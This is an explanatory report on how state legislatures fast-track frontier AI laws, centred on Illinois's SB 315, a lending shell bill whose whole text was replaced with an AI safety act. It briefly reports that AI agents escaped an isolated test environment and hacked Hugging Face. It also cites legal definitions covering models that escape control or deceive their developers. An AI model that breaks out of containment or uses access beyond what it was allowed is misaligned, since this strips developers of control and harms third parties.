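# Fast legislative routes for frontier AI rules: replace-everything amendments and what they do to committee review

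## How legislatures normally examine a bill, and what frontier AI laws require

In a US state legislature, a member normally introduces a bill, a committee that specialises in the subject holds a hearing on it, the full chamber votes, the other chamber repeats these steps, and the governor signs or vetoes the bill. Legislatures can move faster by replacing the entire text of a well-advanced bill with a different law, suspending their own rules, attaching a provision to a bill that they feel bound to pass, or passing a law on the understanding that they will soon rewrite it.

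Legislatures have used fast routes to pass several laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* turned a bill about lending into the state's 2026 AI safety law by "replacing everything after the enacting clause". How much a legislature loses by doing this depends on what the ordinary process contributes and how much the exact wording of these laws matters.

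### From introduction to signature

California is a useful example because the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process* describes the whole process there, and most other states differ only in the details. A member of the 40-seat Senate or the 80-seat Assembly takes an idea to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, which drafts it as a bill. At first reading, the house hears the bill's number, author and title. Ordinarily, nobody may act on the bill for the next 30 days, which gives outsiders time to find and read it. The house's Rules Committee then assigns the bill to a policy committee by subject, so a bill on health facilities goes to the health committee. A bill that requires spending must also pass a fiscal committee, called Appropriations in both houses. According to *CA Legislative Explainer* (Micheli, 2024), the vast majority of California bills go through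 both kinds of committee.

After its committees approve it, the bill returns to the floor for a second reading, and a third can follow as early as the next day. At third reading, the author explains the bill, members discuss it and the house takes a roll-call vote. Most bills need 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly, a majority of all members, not just of those present. Bills that take effect immediately ordinarily need 27 and 54. In Illinois, a bill needs 60 votes in the House and 30 in the Senate, according to the ACLU of Illinois' *Illinois State Legislature FAQ*.

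The second chamber then repeats the sequence. If it changes the bill, the first chamber must vote on whether to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. If the first chamber refuses, three senators and three Assembly members try to settle the differences in a conference committee. Concurrence matters for the fast routes because, when new text appears late in the second chamber, it may be the first chamber's only chance to vote on that text.

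The governor acts last and can sign the bill, let it become law unsigned, or veto it. California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, though the California Budget & Policy Center calls overrides "extremely rare".

### What a committee hearing produces

Most of the examination happens in committee, and a good part of it happens before the committee meets. The Illinois constitution requires committees to give "reasonable public notice" of their meetings and of the subjects they will consider (FindLaw, *Constitution of the State of Illinois Art. IV, § 7*, 2025). In California, a bill must appear in the Daily File, each house's published agenda, four days before a policy committee hears it, according to a Politico Pro guide (2019).

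Notice gives outsiders a chance to send letters about a bill before its hearing. A committee consultant, who is a member of the professional staff, writes an analysis of the bill before the hearing. According to a California State Senate guide, the analysis usually covers current law, what the bill would do, the background, any questions the consultant has, and who supports and opposes the bill. Capitol Weekly explains that letters can shape the analysis and may be reflected in it if they arrive early enough, usually at least a week ahead. In Wisconsin, service agencies do similar research. They may find that a bill conflicts with federal law, or that scientific studies have shown similar policies to fail, according to the Wisconsin State Legislature.

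Legislators often learn less from oral testimony than its reputation suggests. Experts and members of the public speak, but Capitol Weekly also describes "Me Too" witnesses, who give only their name, affiliation and position on the bill. A legislator who wants to know what a particular clause does will probably learn more from the consultant's paper.

Hearings are also an occasion for bargaining, as with California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). When the bill reached the California State Assembly's privacy committee in 2025, the Assembly's Judiciary Committee had already approved it by 12 votes to 0. The privacy committee's amendments drew on an expert working group's report. Developers would have to state the capability levels at which a model becomes dangerous and disclose when a model exceeded them. A company would count as a "large developer" only if its annual revenue passed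 $100 million, which spared small startups. Developers would also have to disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control in an emergency. The enacted text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI legislation, sets the revenue threshold at $500 million and does not list shutdown ability among the required disclosures. It still requires each large developer to address capability thresholds. So even on the ordinary path, the bill changed after the committee amended it, including which companies it covered.

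Most bills that fail do so in committee, because of how the procedure works. A California bill needs a majority of the committee's full membership, so abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting no. It needs that majority in every committee it visits, commonly two in each house. A fiscal committee can also place a bill on its suspense file, a holding list, and leave it there until the deadline passes. By contrast, legislative leaders rarely bring a bill to the floor without a fair idea of how the vote will go. A route that avoids committees therefore saves time and also skips the stage where a proposal is most likely to fail.

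### Six checks on a bill

The ordinary path offers a bill six separate kinds of scrutiny:

1. A subject-expert committee, whose members and staff know the field well enough to notice what is missing.
2. Public notice of the text and of the hearing, early enough for outsiders to respond.
3. Testimony on the record from supporters, opponents and people with relevant expertise.
4. A written analysis that explains the present law, the proposed change and the open questions.
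5. Fiscal review, in which a committee asks what the bill will cost the state, including the cost of any agency that has to enforce it.
6. Time between the final text and the vote, so that members and outsiders can read the words that will become law.

The later sections assess every case against the same six checks. The answer is often partial, because each check applies to a particular text, and a bill can keep its number after its contents are replaced. A banking committee's review of a lending bill does not count once the bill has been rewritten to cover AI. But if a technology committee examined an earlier AI bill and its wording then moved into a new vehicle, meaning an existing bill that carries text it did not originally contain, much of that work still counts. Even a full set of checks does not guarantee careful scrutiny, since a committee can hold a hearing without asking useful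 questions.

### What the three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as sharing a "common regulatory template". California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature later rewrote, and Illinois's SB 315 followed in July 2026. Ziosi and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California's model responds to the concern that lawmakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose those practices, and gives public bodies some means of checking the companies' claims.

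All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any used for later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer". The laws place heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

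Most of those duties refer to "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model escaping the control of its developer or user.

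A large developer must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework covers ten topics, including danger thresholds, the security of unreleased models and risks from the company's internal use of its models. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on a new model before or at release, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessment of the risks from internal use, quarterly by default. Every frontier developer must report "critical safety incidents", and must do so within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

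The state laws differ mainly in deadlines, audits and fines, as a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) shows.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for ordinary incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
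| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Ownership statement filed with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

None of the three laws forbids a company from releasing a dangerous model. MultiState reported that New York's bill, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, barred developers from releasing a model if they judged that doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The rewritten act has no such clause.

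### How much depends on single clauses

Frontier AI laws consist largely of definitions, and changing a few words can decide whether a duty, such as incident reporting, applies at all. In July 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that state law arguably did not oblige OpenAI to report this. The three laws define a critical safety incident identically, and three of the four categories require actual harm. The theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls. It applies only outside a test designed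 to provoke such deception, and only if the behaviour demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this last condition was the hardest to meet.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, was firmer, telling an August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. His office added that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, so some of the narrowness may be deliberate. OpenAI has since asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. All three legislatures had settled their texts before the breach, and critics have the advantage of hindsight. But even before the breach, a reader could see from the words "results in death or bodily injury"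 in the definition that a stolen model goes unreported under that category if no one gets hurt. A consultant's list of questions is a natural place to raise the point.

Companies write the frameworks they must comply with, which raises a different problem of wording. Fortune (2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". California requires a framework that "describes how" a developer approaches each topic. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer handles it, which arguably gives New York's attorney general a better case against a vague document.

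Every frontier developer must report critical incidents, but New York's and Illinois's penalty clauses for failing to report name only large frontier developers, and O'Melveny describes California's penalties in the same terms. A frontier developer below the $500 million threshold must therefore report, but faces no fine under those clauses if it doesn't. The audit in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* checks compliance only with "this Section", which contains the framework and transparency duties. The deadline for incident reports is in a different section, so the audit does not cover it.

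The final Illinois text also appears to contain two obvious drafting errors. One clause exempts whistleblower reports that employees make "under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 concerns something else. Another clause penalises anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing an ownership statement. The act defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" but not "large frontier model", and New York's act has the same undefined phrase in the same place. A court could probably work out what the drafters meant in both cases, and neither error undermines the law. But staff analysts and opponents' lawyers tend to catch such mistakes when they have a few days to read the final text.

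## Amendments that replace the whole text of a bill

An Illinois bill opens with a title, such as "AN ACT concerning business", and an enacting clause, "Be it enacted by the People of the State of Illinois". The proposed law follows. A replace-everything amendment deletes all of the proposed law and substitutes a different text, and the legislature continues to treat the result as the same bill.

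Replacing the whole text of a bill is useful because the bill keeps its number. A senator who files a new bill has to start with a new number and a first reading. If she replaces the text of an old bill instead, every step that the chamber has completed under the old number still counts, including the readings, the committee's approval and the place on the calendar. The old bill has also already met the deadline for introducing bills, which legislatures usually set early in a session. The final version of Illinois's AI safety act, which the Illinois General Assembly published after both chambers had passed it, still carries the drafting number LRB104 06438 SPS 16474 b. The state's bill drafters had given that number to a one-sentence measure on predatory loans.

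When an amendment replaces a bill's whole text, the bill's record no longer matches its contents, because legislators scrutinized and co-sponsored the old text. If the old bill contained a real proposal, the amendment removes it, and its supporters have to find another bill for it. Many legislatures have rules on subject and timing that limit such substitutions, with varying success.

### Names in different states

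Californians call replacing a bill's whole text "gut and amend". Arizona legislators call the amendment a "strike-everything" amendment, or "striker". In Colorado the usual term is "strike-below", because the amendment strikes everything below the enacting clause, and in Minnesota it is "delete-everything" or "delete-all". In Illinois, people tend to talk about the bill whose text is replaced, which they call the "shell" or "vehicle", instead of the amendment.

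"Gut and amend" normally implies that the bill's subject has changed, while the Colorado and Minnesota terms mean only that its text has been replaced. A member can replace the text of her own bill without changing its subject, because a clean redraft is easier to read than many separate edits. A reader who learns that a Minnesota bill has received a delete-everything amendment therefore has little idea whether anything unusual has happened.

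### Similar procedures, and some borderline cases

A committee that has heavily rewritten a bill may report a complete new version, called a committee substitute, instead of a list of changes. On paper, this can look identical to an amendment that replaces the bill with text on a different subject. But a committee substitute keeps the bill's subject, and the members voting on the new version have usually just held a hearing on it.

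A rider adds an unrelated provision to a bill and leaves the rest of the text in place. Its sponsors rely on the bill's popularity, since colleagues who want the bill must accept the rider as well. A replace-everything amendment removes the bill's original text, so its sponsors want the bill for its position in the legislative process.

Legislators also expand bills. If they extend a bill licensing payday lenders to cover every consumer lender, the committee's earlier work still applies to part of the bill, and people who follow lending law will probably notice the change. Those people have no reason to look for AI rules in a lending bill.

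A shell bill is a bill introduced with no real content so that a later amendment can fill it. Most shell bills expire, and most of those that become law do so through a replace-everything amendment. A legislature can also use such an amendment to replace the text of a bill that had a serious purpose.

An amendment counts as replace-everything because of its form alone, but the damage it does depends on how far it changes the bill's subject and how many stages the bill has already passed. An amendment that keeps one harmless sentence of the old bill and replaces the other forty pages falls outside the strict definition, though the effect is the same for anyone trying to follow the bill. An amendment that deletes everything and then restores nearly all of it with a few corrections meets the definition but does almost no harm. Two amendments to Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), eight days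 apart, begin with the same instruction to replace everything after the enacting clause. Amendment 1 turned a lending bill into an AI bill. Amendment 2 replaced that AI bill with a longer one, and so worked much like a committee substitute.

### Senate Bill 315 as a shell

Don Harmon, the president of the Illinois Senate, introduced SB 315 on 24 January 2025. The text, in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* (2025), "makes technical changes" to the section of the Predatory Loan Prevention Act that gives the act its name. The only change appears to be a repeated "the" in the section's printed text.

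Harmon filed others like it. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0318* (2025), filed the same day, treats the Illinois Fairness in Lending Act in the same way and has a doubled "and". Two weeks earlier, House Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch had filed SB 315's exact text twice on one day, in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB0231* (2025) and *HB0232* (2025). Adjusting one sentence doesn't require three copies of a bill, so leaders evidently keep a stock of blank ones. The practice was not new, since the Illinois General Assembly's *SB1806* (2023), from the previous legislature, has the same wording.

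*IL SB0315* (2026), a day-by-day history from the bill tracker LegiScan, gives SB 315's short title as "BUSINESS-TECH". The Senate sent the bill to the Executive Committee on 12 March 2025. The committee approved it 11–0 a week later, and it had its second reading on 20 March. The Senate then scheduled a third reading but did not hold it on the scheduled date. On 11 April the bill went back to Assignments, the committee through which the Senate's leaders route legislation, and stayed there for nearly thirteen months.

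The lending bill that Illinois turned into its AI law had no content, so replacing its text deprived no borrower of a reform. It is therefore slightly misleading to say that Illinois wrote its AI law into a lending bill. But the Senate also had nothing to examine when it completed the first reading, committee vote and second reading, and those stages still counted towards the passage of the AI law.

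### From first text to final vote in sixteen days

On Thursday 7 May 2026, the Assignments Committee released SB 315 and put it back on the calendar for third reading on 12 May. On 7 May, the bill's public text still contained the sentence about predatory loans.

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed Amendment 1 on Monday 11 May. The version that the Illinois General Assembly published already contains a complete Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. On Tuesday, the Assignments Committee sent the amendment to the Executive Committee, and Edly-Allen became the bill's chief sponsor. On Wednesday, the Executive Committee recommended the amendment 13–0. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that lawmakers announced the bill that day as part of a package of eight. In *Edly-Allen advances new AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*, an Illinois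 Senate Democrats statement from the committee stage, she argued that AI "is advancing rapidly" and that the state should have safeguards before a preventable catastrophe.

The Senate then moved its deadline for third readings from 15 to 22 May, which gave the negotiators another week. Edly-Allen filed Amendment 2, the second complete replacement, on Tuesday 19 May. The Executive Committee recommended it on 20 May, again 13–0. The same day, Sue Rezin joined as the first Republican chief co-sponsor, and Edly-Allen filed Amendment 3. She filed Amendment 4 on Thursday 21 May.

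That Thursday, Assignments cleared Amendments 3 and 4 for the floor without sending them to Executive. The Senate recalled the bill from third reading to second, where it could amend the text, and adopted all four amendments in order. It then returned the bill to third reading and passed it 52–5. The five opponents were all Republicans, according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*. The House received the bill the same day, held its first reading and assigned it to its own Executive Committee. Representative Daniel Didech, a Democrat who had proposed an AI safety law the year before, took over from Speaker Welch as lead sponsor in the House.

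| Amendment | Filed | Main effect | Executive Committee | Days before the Senate's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 May | Replaced the lending text with an AI safety act | 13–0 on 13 May | 10 |
| 2 | 19 May | Replaced that act with a longer version | 13–0 on 20 May | 2 |
| 3 | 20 May | Deleted a sentence restricting local governments | No hearing | 1 |
| 4 | 21 May | Deleted two sentences on modified models | No hearing | 0 |

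On Monday 25 May, Memorial Day, the House voted 66–29 to suspend Rule 21, which covers the notice that committees must post before they hear a bill. On Tuesday the committee voted 12–0 to approve SB 315 and the House gave it a second reading. The House passed it 110–0 on Wednesday 27 May. None of the 29 members who had opposed the waiver voted against the bill. The vote totals don't show whether they had objected to the short notice itself or whether the minority party habitually opposes such motions.

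Didech filed a motion to reconsider right after the vote and withdrew it two days later. LegiScan records the bill as having passed both houses on 29 May. The House had not changed the bill, so the Senate did not need to vote on concurrence.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on Monday 6 July, though some accounts say 7 July. The Daily Herald reported the Monday signing in a story that was already online on Tuesday 7 July.

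### The ordinary bill that stayed behind

Illinois already had a bill called the AI Safety Measures Act, Senate Bill 3312, which Edly-Allen had introduced on 3 February 2026. The Senate assigned it to the Executive committee on 17 February. The next day it went to a panel called AI and Social Media, apparently a subcommittee of Executive, which also had several bills on chatbots, online safety and the labelling of AI-generated material (Illinois General Assembly, *Senate AI and Social Media*, 2026). The Senate extended the bill's deadline four times, but the panel recorded no vote. On 22 May, the day after SB 315 passed the Senate, the bill returned to the Assignments committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3312*, 2026).

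Ten senators co-sponsored SB 3312. Napoleon Harris III joined on 14 May, three days after Edly-Allen filed the replacement text in SB 315. Co-sponsorship does not transfer between bills, so supporters had to add their names to SB 315 separately, and seven of the ten did.

The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799* (2026), by Representative Kimberly Du Buclet, has a similar synopsis but made even less progress. It went to the House Rules Committee on 6 February and never left it.

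For a bill first drafted in May, the switch to SB 315 would have saved a whole session, because the introduction deadline would have passed. It may have saved less time here, because SB 3312 was still eligible and had the same final deadline as SB 315, 22 May. On 11 May, Edly-Allen could have offered the same text as an amendment to SB 3312, and the Executive Committee could have heard it on the same Wednesday. The bill would then have needed release from the AI panel, a second reading, and a third reading on another day. These steps could have been completed by the deadline, though the late redraft of 19 May would have left very little time.

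The shell seems to have spared the Senate a panel vote, a second reading and some risk that a delay would kill the bill, but it did not save months. The process was rushed mostly because of when lawmakers produced the text, and an ordinary bill that received the same amendment on the same day would have had nearly as little time for review. Leaders may also have found it convenient to use consecutive bill numbers for a package. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 316* (2026) shows that by 20 May the next bill in the sequence contained rules for AI chatbots.

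### Where the audit requirement came from

The yearly audit did not enter the Illinois bill through a last-minute amendment. Such an audit requirement would be the most worrying thing to find in one, because legislators could borrow less from California and New York for the audit than for any other part of the law.

Didech had proposed it fifteen months earlier in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025). The bill required a developer to hire "a reputable third-party auditor" at least once each calendar year and to publish the auditor's report within 90 days of its completion. It applied to anyone who had trained a model with at least $100 million worth of computing. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had followed its own safety protocol, and would have listed any places where the protocol was too unclear to tell.

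Edly-Allen's bills of February 2026 differed on audits. The official synopsis of SB 3312 covers safety frameworks, incident reports, penalties, a review of definitions by the state's technology department, and a public cloud computing service called ILCompute. It does not mention audits, though a synopsis can leave things out. Edly-Allen filed the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), which dealt with chatbots as well as frontier models, on the same day. Its synopsis does list "third party audits of large frontier developers". Amendment 1 to SB 315 looks like a merger of the two bills. It has the name and outline of SB 3312, without ILCompute or the technology department's review, and the audits of SB 3261.

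The audit duty entered SB 315 on 11 May with the first AI text. The Senate's Executive Committee voted twice on a bill that contained it, and the House committee voted once.

Amendment 2 changed how the audits would work. An earlier Daily Herald report traced the later revisions to concerns from Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency. Some of the changes in the text published by the Illinois General Assembly make the audits more demanding. An auditor must have demonstrated competence, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The audit report must describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest.

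Other changes favour developers. The first audits moved from January 2027 to January 2028. Amendment 1 required the auditor to assess in detail the steps taken to comply and to identify instances of noncompliance. Under Amendment 2, the auditor describes whether the developer has "substantially complied" and reports "material deviations". Developers may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking.

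The revision also reduced what state officials can see. Amendment 1 let the attorney general and the emergency agency obtain the audit report with redactions "only to the extent required by federal law". Amendment 2 lets the developer withhold from them whatever it may withhold from the public, including trade secrets and material affecting its cybersecurity. An attorney general who suspects a violation may have to work from a redacted copy until she uses other legal powers to get the rest.

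Amendment 2 made an even broader change to the role of federal law. Amendment 1 had allowed the agency to adopt rules naming federal standards that a developer could follow in place of the state's incident-reporting duties. Amendment 2 extended this option to the whole act, provided the federal standard also requires independent audits, and replaced the rulemaking with a notice on the agency's website. If the federal government adopts a comparable law, this clause could matter more than the audit clause.

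All of these changes were public for one day before the Senate committee voted and two days before the full Senate did. There was a reasonable case for each change, and the people with the most direct interest had asked for several of them. An outsider who had studied Amendment 1 in order to comment on it would have had the wrong text by the following Tuesday.

### How the bill fares on the six checks

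No specialist committee approved the text. The AI and Social Media panel had SB 3312 and SB 3261 for three months and recorded no vote on SB 3312. The Executive Committees of both chambers did vote on the text. The Senate committee, which has a general remit, approved it unanimously, as it had the predatory-loan sentence a year earlier. SB 3312 would have had to return to that committee anyway, so the text missed the panel's contribution but still received committee review.

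The public had little notice at any stage. Amendment 1 was filed two days before the committee voted on it, and Amendment 2 one day before. The bill was publicly announced on the day of the first committee vote, too late for a letter to influence that vote. The House hearing took place five days after the referral. Those five days included a holiday weekend, and the House had to waive its notice rule.

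TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, testified on the bill, and the changes in Amendment 2 suggest that legislators listened to the organisations that reached them. Most of those organisations already had a stake in the bill and could respond within a day or two. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. A security researcher or small developer who heard about it from the news of 13 May would have had to respond very quickly.

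LegiScan's page links to three versions of the bill and the four amendments, but to no committee analysis. Legislative staff may have briefed members privately, but that would have helped only the members. The text itself offers some indirect evidence. Amendment 2 introduced both of the apparent drafting errors that remain in the law, neither of which is in Amendment 1: the reference to employee reports "under Section 30" and the undefined term "large frontier model". Section 30 was the whistleblower section in Didech's 2025 bill, so the reference may be left over from an older draft, although that is a guess.

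Readers did spot other problems in the same text. One sentence of Amendment 2 would have stopped home-rule cities, which can make their own laws on most local matters, from regulating "disclosures related to the use of artificial intelligence in commercial communications with consumers". Such disclosures have little to do with frontier models. Amendment 3, as the Illinois General Assembly published it, contains only an instruction to delete that sentence.

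Amendment 4 made a more important change. Amendment 2 had said that a company was not a "frontier developer" when an unaffiliated person created a modified version of its model. The drafters probably meant that the original company should not be responsible for the modified version. Read literally, though, the sentence could have exempted a company from the whole act as soon as any outsider adapted its model, which happens constantly to models whose weights are public. The Illinois General Assembly's text of Amendment 4 removes that sentence and a companion sentence that made the outsider responsible if the outsider met the definition. Readers of the final law have to work out from the general definitions who is responsible for a modified model, a question that a hearing could have addressed.

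No committee heard Amendments 3 and 4, which is, strictly speaking, the clearest failure in the process. The practical effect was small because both amendments only deleted sentences that had been in the bill for a day or two, and the Executive Committee had already approved Amendment 1, which never contained those sentences. Amendment 2 did have a hearing, but it contained the changes that deserved more time.

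The bill's history shows no fiscal note and no referral to an appropriations committee, although the act requires the emergency agency to run a reporting system, publish guidance, write annual reports and keep a register of developers. Two drafting decisions made fiscal review less important. Dropping ILCompute removed what was probably the largest expense, and Amendment 2 requires large developers to pay the cost of administering the act in proportionate shares. The agency itself estimates that cost, so developers have reason to care about the figure, but no legislative committee appears to have asked for an estimate before the vote.

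The House had more time with the final text before voting than the Senate did. The Senate passed the bill on the day it received Amendment 4. The House voted on the same text six days later, after readings on three separate days.

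## Rules on subject, timing and committee referral

On 21 May 2026 the Illinois Senate changed the text of SB 315 and passed the bill the same day. Rules in California and New York would have made the senators wait, and one in Colorado would probably have kept AI out of a lending bill. How well such rules work depends on their wording and on whether they are chamber rules or part of the constitution. A chamber can vote to set aside its own rules, but it can set aside a constitutional rule only if the constitution provides a way.

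Rules on subject, timing and committee referral would be weak if they were set by ordinary statute. The Arizona House of Representatives' *Adopted Rules of the 57th Legislature*, the rulebook for 2025 and 2026, ranks the House's own rules above any statute on procedure.

### Rules on a bill's subject

A single-subject rule limits what a finished bill may contain. Under the *Constitution of the State of Illinois*, bills "shall be confined to one subject", except for appropriations bills and bills that codify or rearrange existing law. Arizona's constitution requires that every act "embrace but one subject and matters properly connected therewith". The Colorado Constitution forbids a bill "containing more than one subject, which shall be clearly expressed in its title". California's constitution has a similar clause, while New York's covers only private and local bills.

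Single-subject clauses stop legislators from combining unrelated measures in one bill to win votes for all of them. They do little against a replace-everything amendment, which removes the old subject along with the old text. A bill that regulates only frontier AI has one subject, even if it dealt with payday loans a week earlier. A rider is more vulnerable to a single-subject challenge because the original text stays in the bill.

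A germaneness rule requires an amendment to be relevant to the bill. Rule 16 of the Arizona House forbids any amendment that would "expand the scope of the original measure" and so give the bill a new purpose. Those words alone would rule out most strikers, the Arizona name for replace-everything amendments. But Rule 16 also presumes that a bill has one subject if it results from a striker and the new material is "designed to accomplish only one purpose". A member who adds an AI clause to a lending bill may therefore be more likely to break the rule than one who replaces the whole bill with AI provisions. The rulebook also requires every amendment to contain the words "amend title to conform", so the title changes to match the new text and doesn't limit it.

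Colorado uses a bill's title to limit amendments. In the state House, the chair may rule, if asked, on whether an amendment is germane and "fits under the title", according to the Colorado House of Representatives' *Selected Rules at a Glance* (2024). Colorado's constitution goes further and forbids amending a bill so "as to change its original purpose", a test that compares the final bill with the original. The legislative article of Illinois's constitution has no such clause.

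SB 315 would have had difficulty under the Colorado clause, since it began as a bill about predatory loans and ended as one about frontier AI. A defender could claim that its purpose never changed only by describing that purpose very generally, perhaps as "regulating business". Colorado also forbids members to introduce a bill "by title only", but that rule would probably not have stopped SB 315, because the introduced bill did have a text, which removed a repeated "the".

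### What fits under "business"

SB 315 left the Senate titled "AN ACT concerning business", according to the Illinois General Assembly's published text. The title comes before the enacting clause, so an amendment that replaces everything after that clause does not change the title. Testing whether the act's main clauses fit under this title and under two narrower ones helps show how much a title can cover.

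| Clause in the AI act | "Business" | "Lending" | "State technology" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, transparency reports, audits | Fits | Does not fit | Doubtful |
| Incident reports to the emergency agency | Fits | Does not fit | The agency's reporting system fits; the companies' duty is doubtful |
| Ownership statements and fees | Fits | Does not fit | Doubtful |
| Whistleblower protection | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
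| Ban on local regulation of frontier models | Fits | Does not fit | Doubtful |
| Exemption of reports from public records requests | Fits, as a consequence of the reporting duties | Does not fit | Probably fits |

Nothing in the act falls under lending, and the act would cover a bank only if the bank trained a frontier model. "State technology" is ambiguous. If the phrase means technology the state itself runs, it covers the reporting system and the records exemption but hardly any of the duties on companies. ILCompute, the public computing service in the abandoned SB 3312, would have fit this reading best. If the phrase means any technology in Illinois, it covers most of the act.

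The subject "business" covers nearly everything in the act. The one small misfit is that a non-profit laboratory could owe duties under the act, because it defines a developer as a "person" and defines "person" to include any "nongovernmental organization".

When a title is as broad as "concerning business", a chair who asks whether an amendment fits under it will seldom find that it doesn't. The public also learns almost nothing about the bill from such a title. If the bill had been titled "concerning predatory loans", the drafters would have had to change the title publicly or use another bill. In Colorado a vague title would carry a legal risk, because any subject that the title doesn't express is void. The Illinois single-subject clause doesn't mention titles.

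### Three readings and days in print

The Illinois constitution requires that a bill "be read by title on three different days in each house", and it contains no waiver. The words "by title" weaken this requirement. SB 315 kept its title throughout, so its Senate readings in early 2025 counted towards a law that nobody drafted until 2026. In *Another view*, the Illinois political journalist Rich Miller (2023) reported that defenders of this practice told him the clause requires only a reading by title.

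A judge took the opposing view in a dissent in *Caulkins v. Pritzker*, a case about the firearms law that Illinois put into an insurance bill in January 2023. The judge argued that the insurance bill read in 2022 was "in no way the firearms bill" that the House approved in 2023 (quoted in Capitol Fax, *Question of the day*, 2023). The dissent better explains the purpose of a readings rule, although the literal wording supports Miller's correspondents. A later section covers how courts have treated the dispute.

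Illinois separately requires that members have the bill and every amendment on their desks "before final passage", but this is a weak rule because five minutes' notice could satisfy it. The Illinois Policy Institute's *Illinois lawmakers should read laws before they pass them* counts nearly 300 bills in the 2019–2020 session on which members voted on the day of an amendment or the day after. The institute is an advocacy group, and some of those amendments may have been trivial. But it also reports that in each of five successive General Assemblies, members voted on hundreds of bills within a day of their being "gutted and replaced".

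Illinois also requires a bill that amends a law to reprint in full each section it changes. In principle this helps readers, but it slowed them down with SB 315. The bill adds an exemption to the state's public records law, so it reprints the whole list of existing exemptions, which covers library records, radon licences, organ transplants and many other subjects. The AI provisions end on page 23, and the list continues well past page 30.

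Arizona also requires readings on three different days, but two-thirds of either house may dispense with them "in case of emergency", according to the Arizona Legislature's *Procedure on bills; approval or disapproval by governor*. Colorado requires a reading by title when a member introduces a bill, then two readings at length on different days in each house. Members can waive the readings at length by unanimous consent, which the House presumes unless someone objects, but not the requirement that a majority of all members vote for the bill on two separate days in each house.

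California has both kinds of rule. Its constitution requires each house to read a bill by title on three days unless two-thirds of the members vote to dispense with this. In 2016 voters approved Proposition 54, which also requires the legislature to have published the bill "in its final form, for at least 72 hours before the vote". Any amendment restarts the wait. The proposition made matching changes to the Government Code, an ordinary statute, as the California Globe explains, but the waiting period binds legislators because it is in the constitution.

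The legislature's leaders cannot waive Proposition 54's notice requirement alone, however large their majority. The governor must first state in writing that skipping the notice is necessary to address a state of emergency that the governor has declared. Two-thirds of the house must then agree in a separate recorded vote (Micheli, 2024, *Can Proposition 54 and the 72-house in Print Rule Be Waived?*).

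New York's waiting period is about as long but much easier to waive. Article III of the state constitution requires that members have a bill on their desks in final form for at least three calendar legislative days before it passes. The governor can waive the wait, even without a declared emergency, by issuing a "message of necessity" that certifies facts that, in the governor's opinion, call for an immediate vote.

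If the Illinois Senate had had to wait 72 hours before voting, it could not have passed the final text by its own deadline of 22 May. Senators received that text, Amendment 4, on 21 May, so the earliest possible vote would have been on 24 May. They could have voted in time on Amendment 2, filed on 19 May, but it contained the sentence that might have exempted any developer whose model an outsider had modified. The Senate would have had to move the deadline again or pass the faulty text and leave the House to correct it.

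Rules on days in print give readers time to find a mistake, but correcting it then requires another three days. In the last week of a session, legislators may decide to leave the mistake in the bill.

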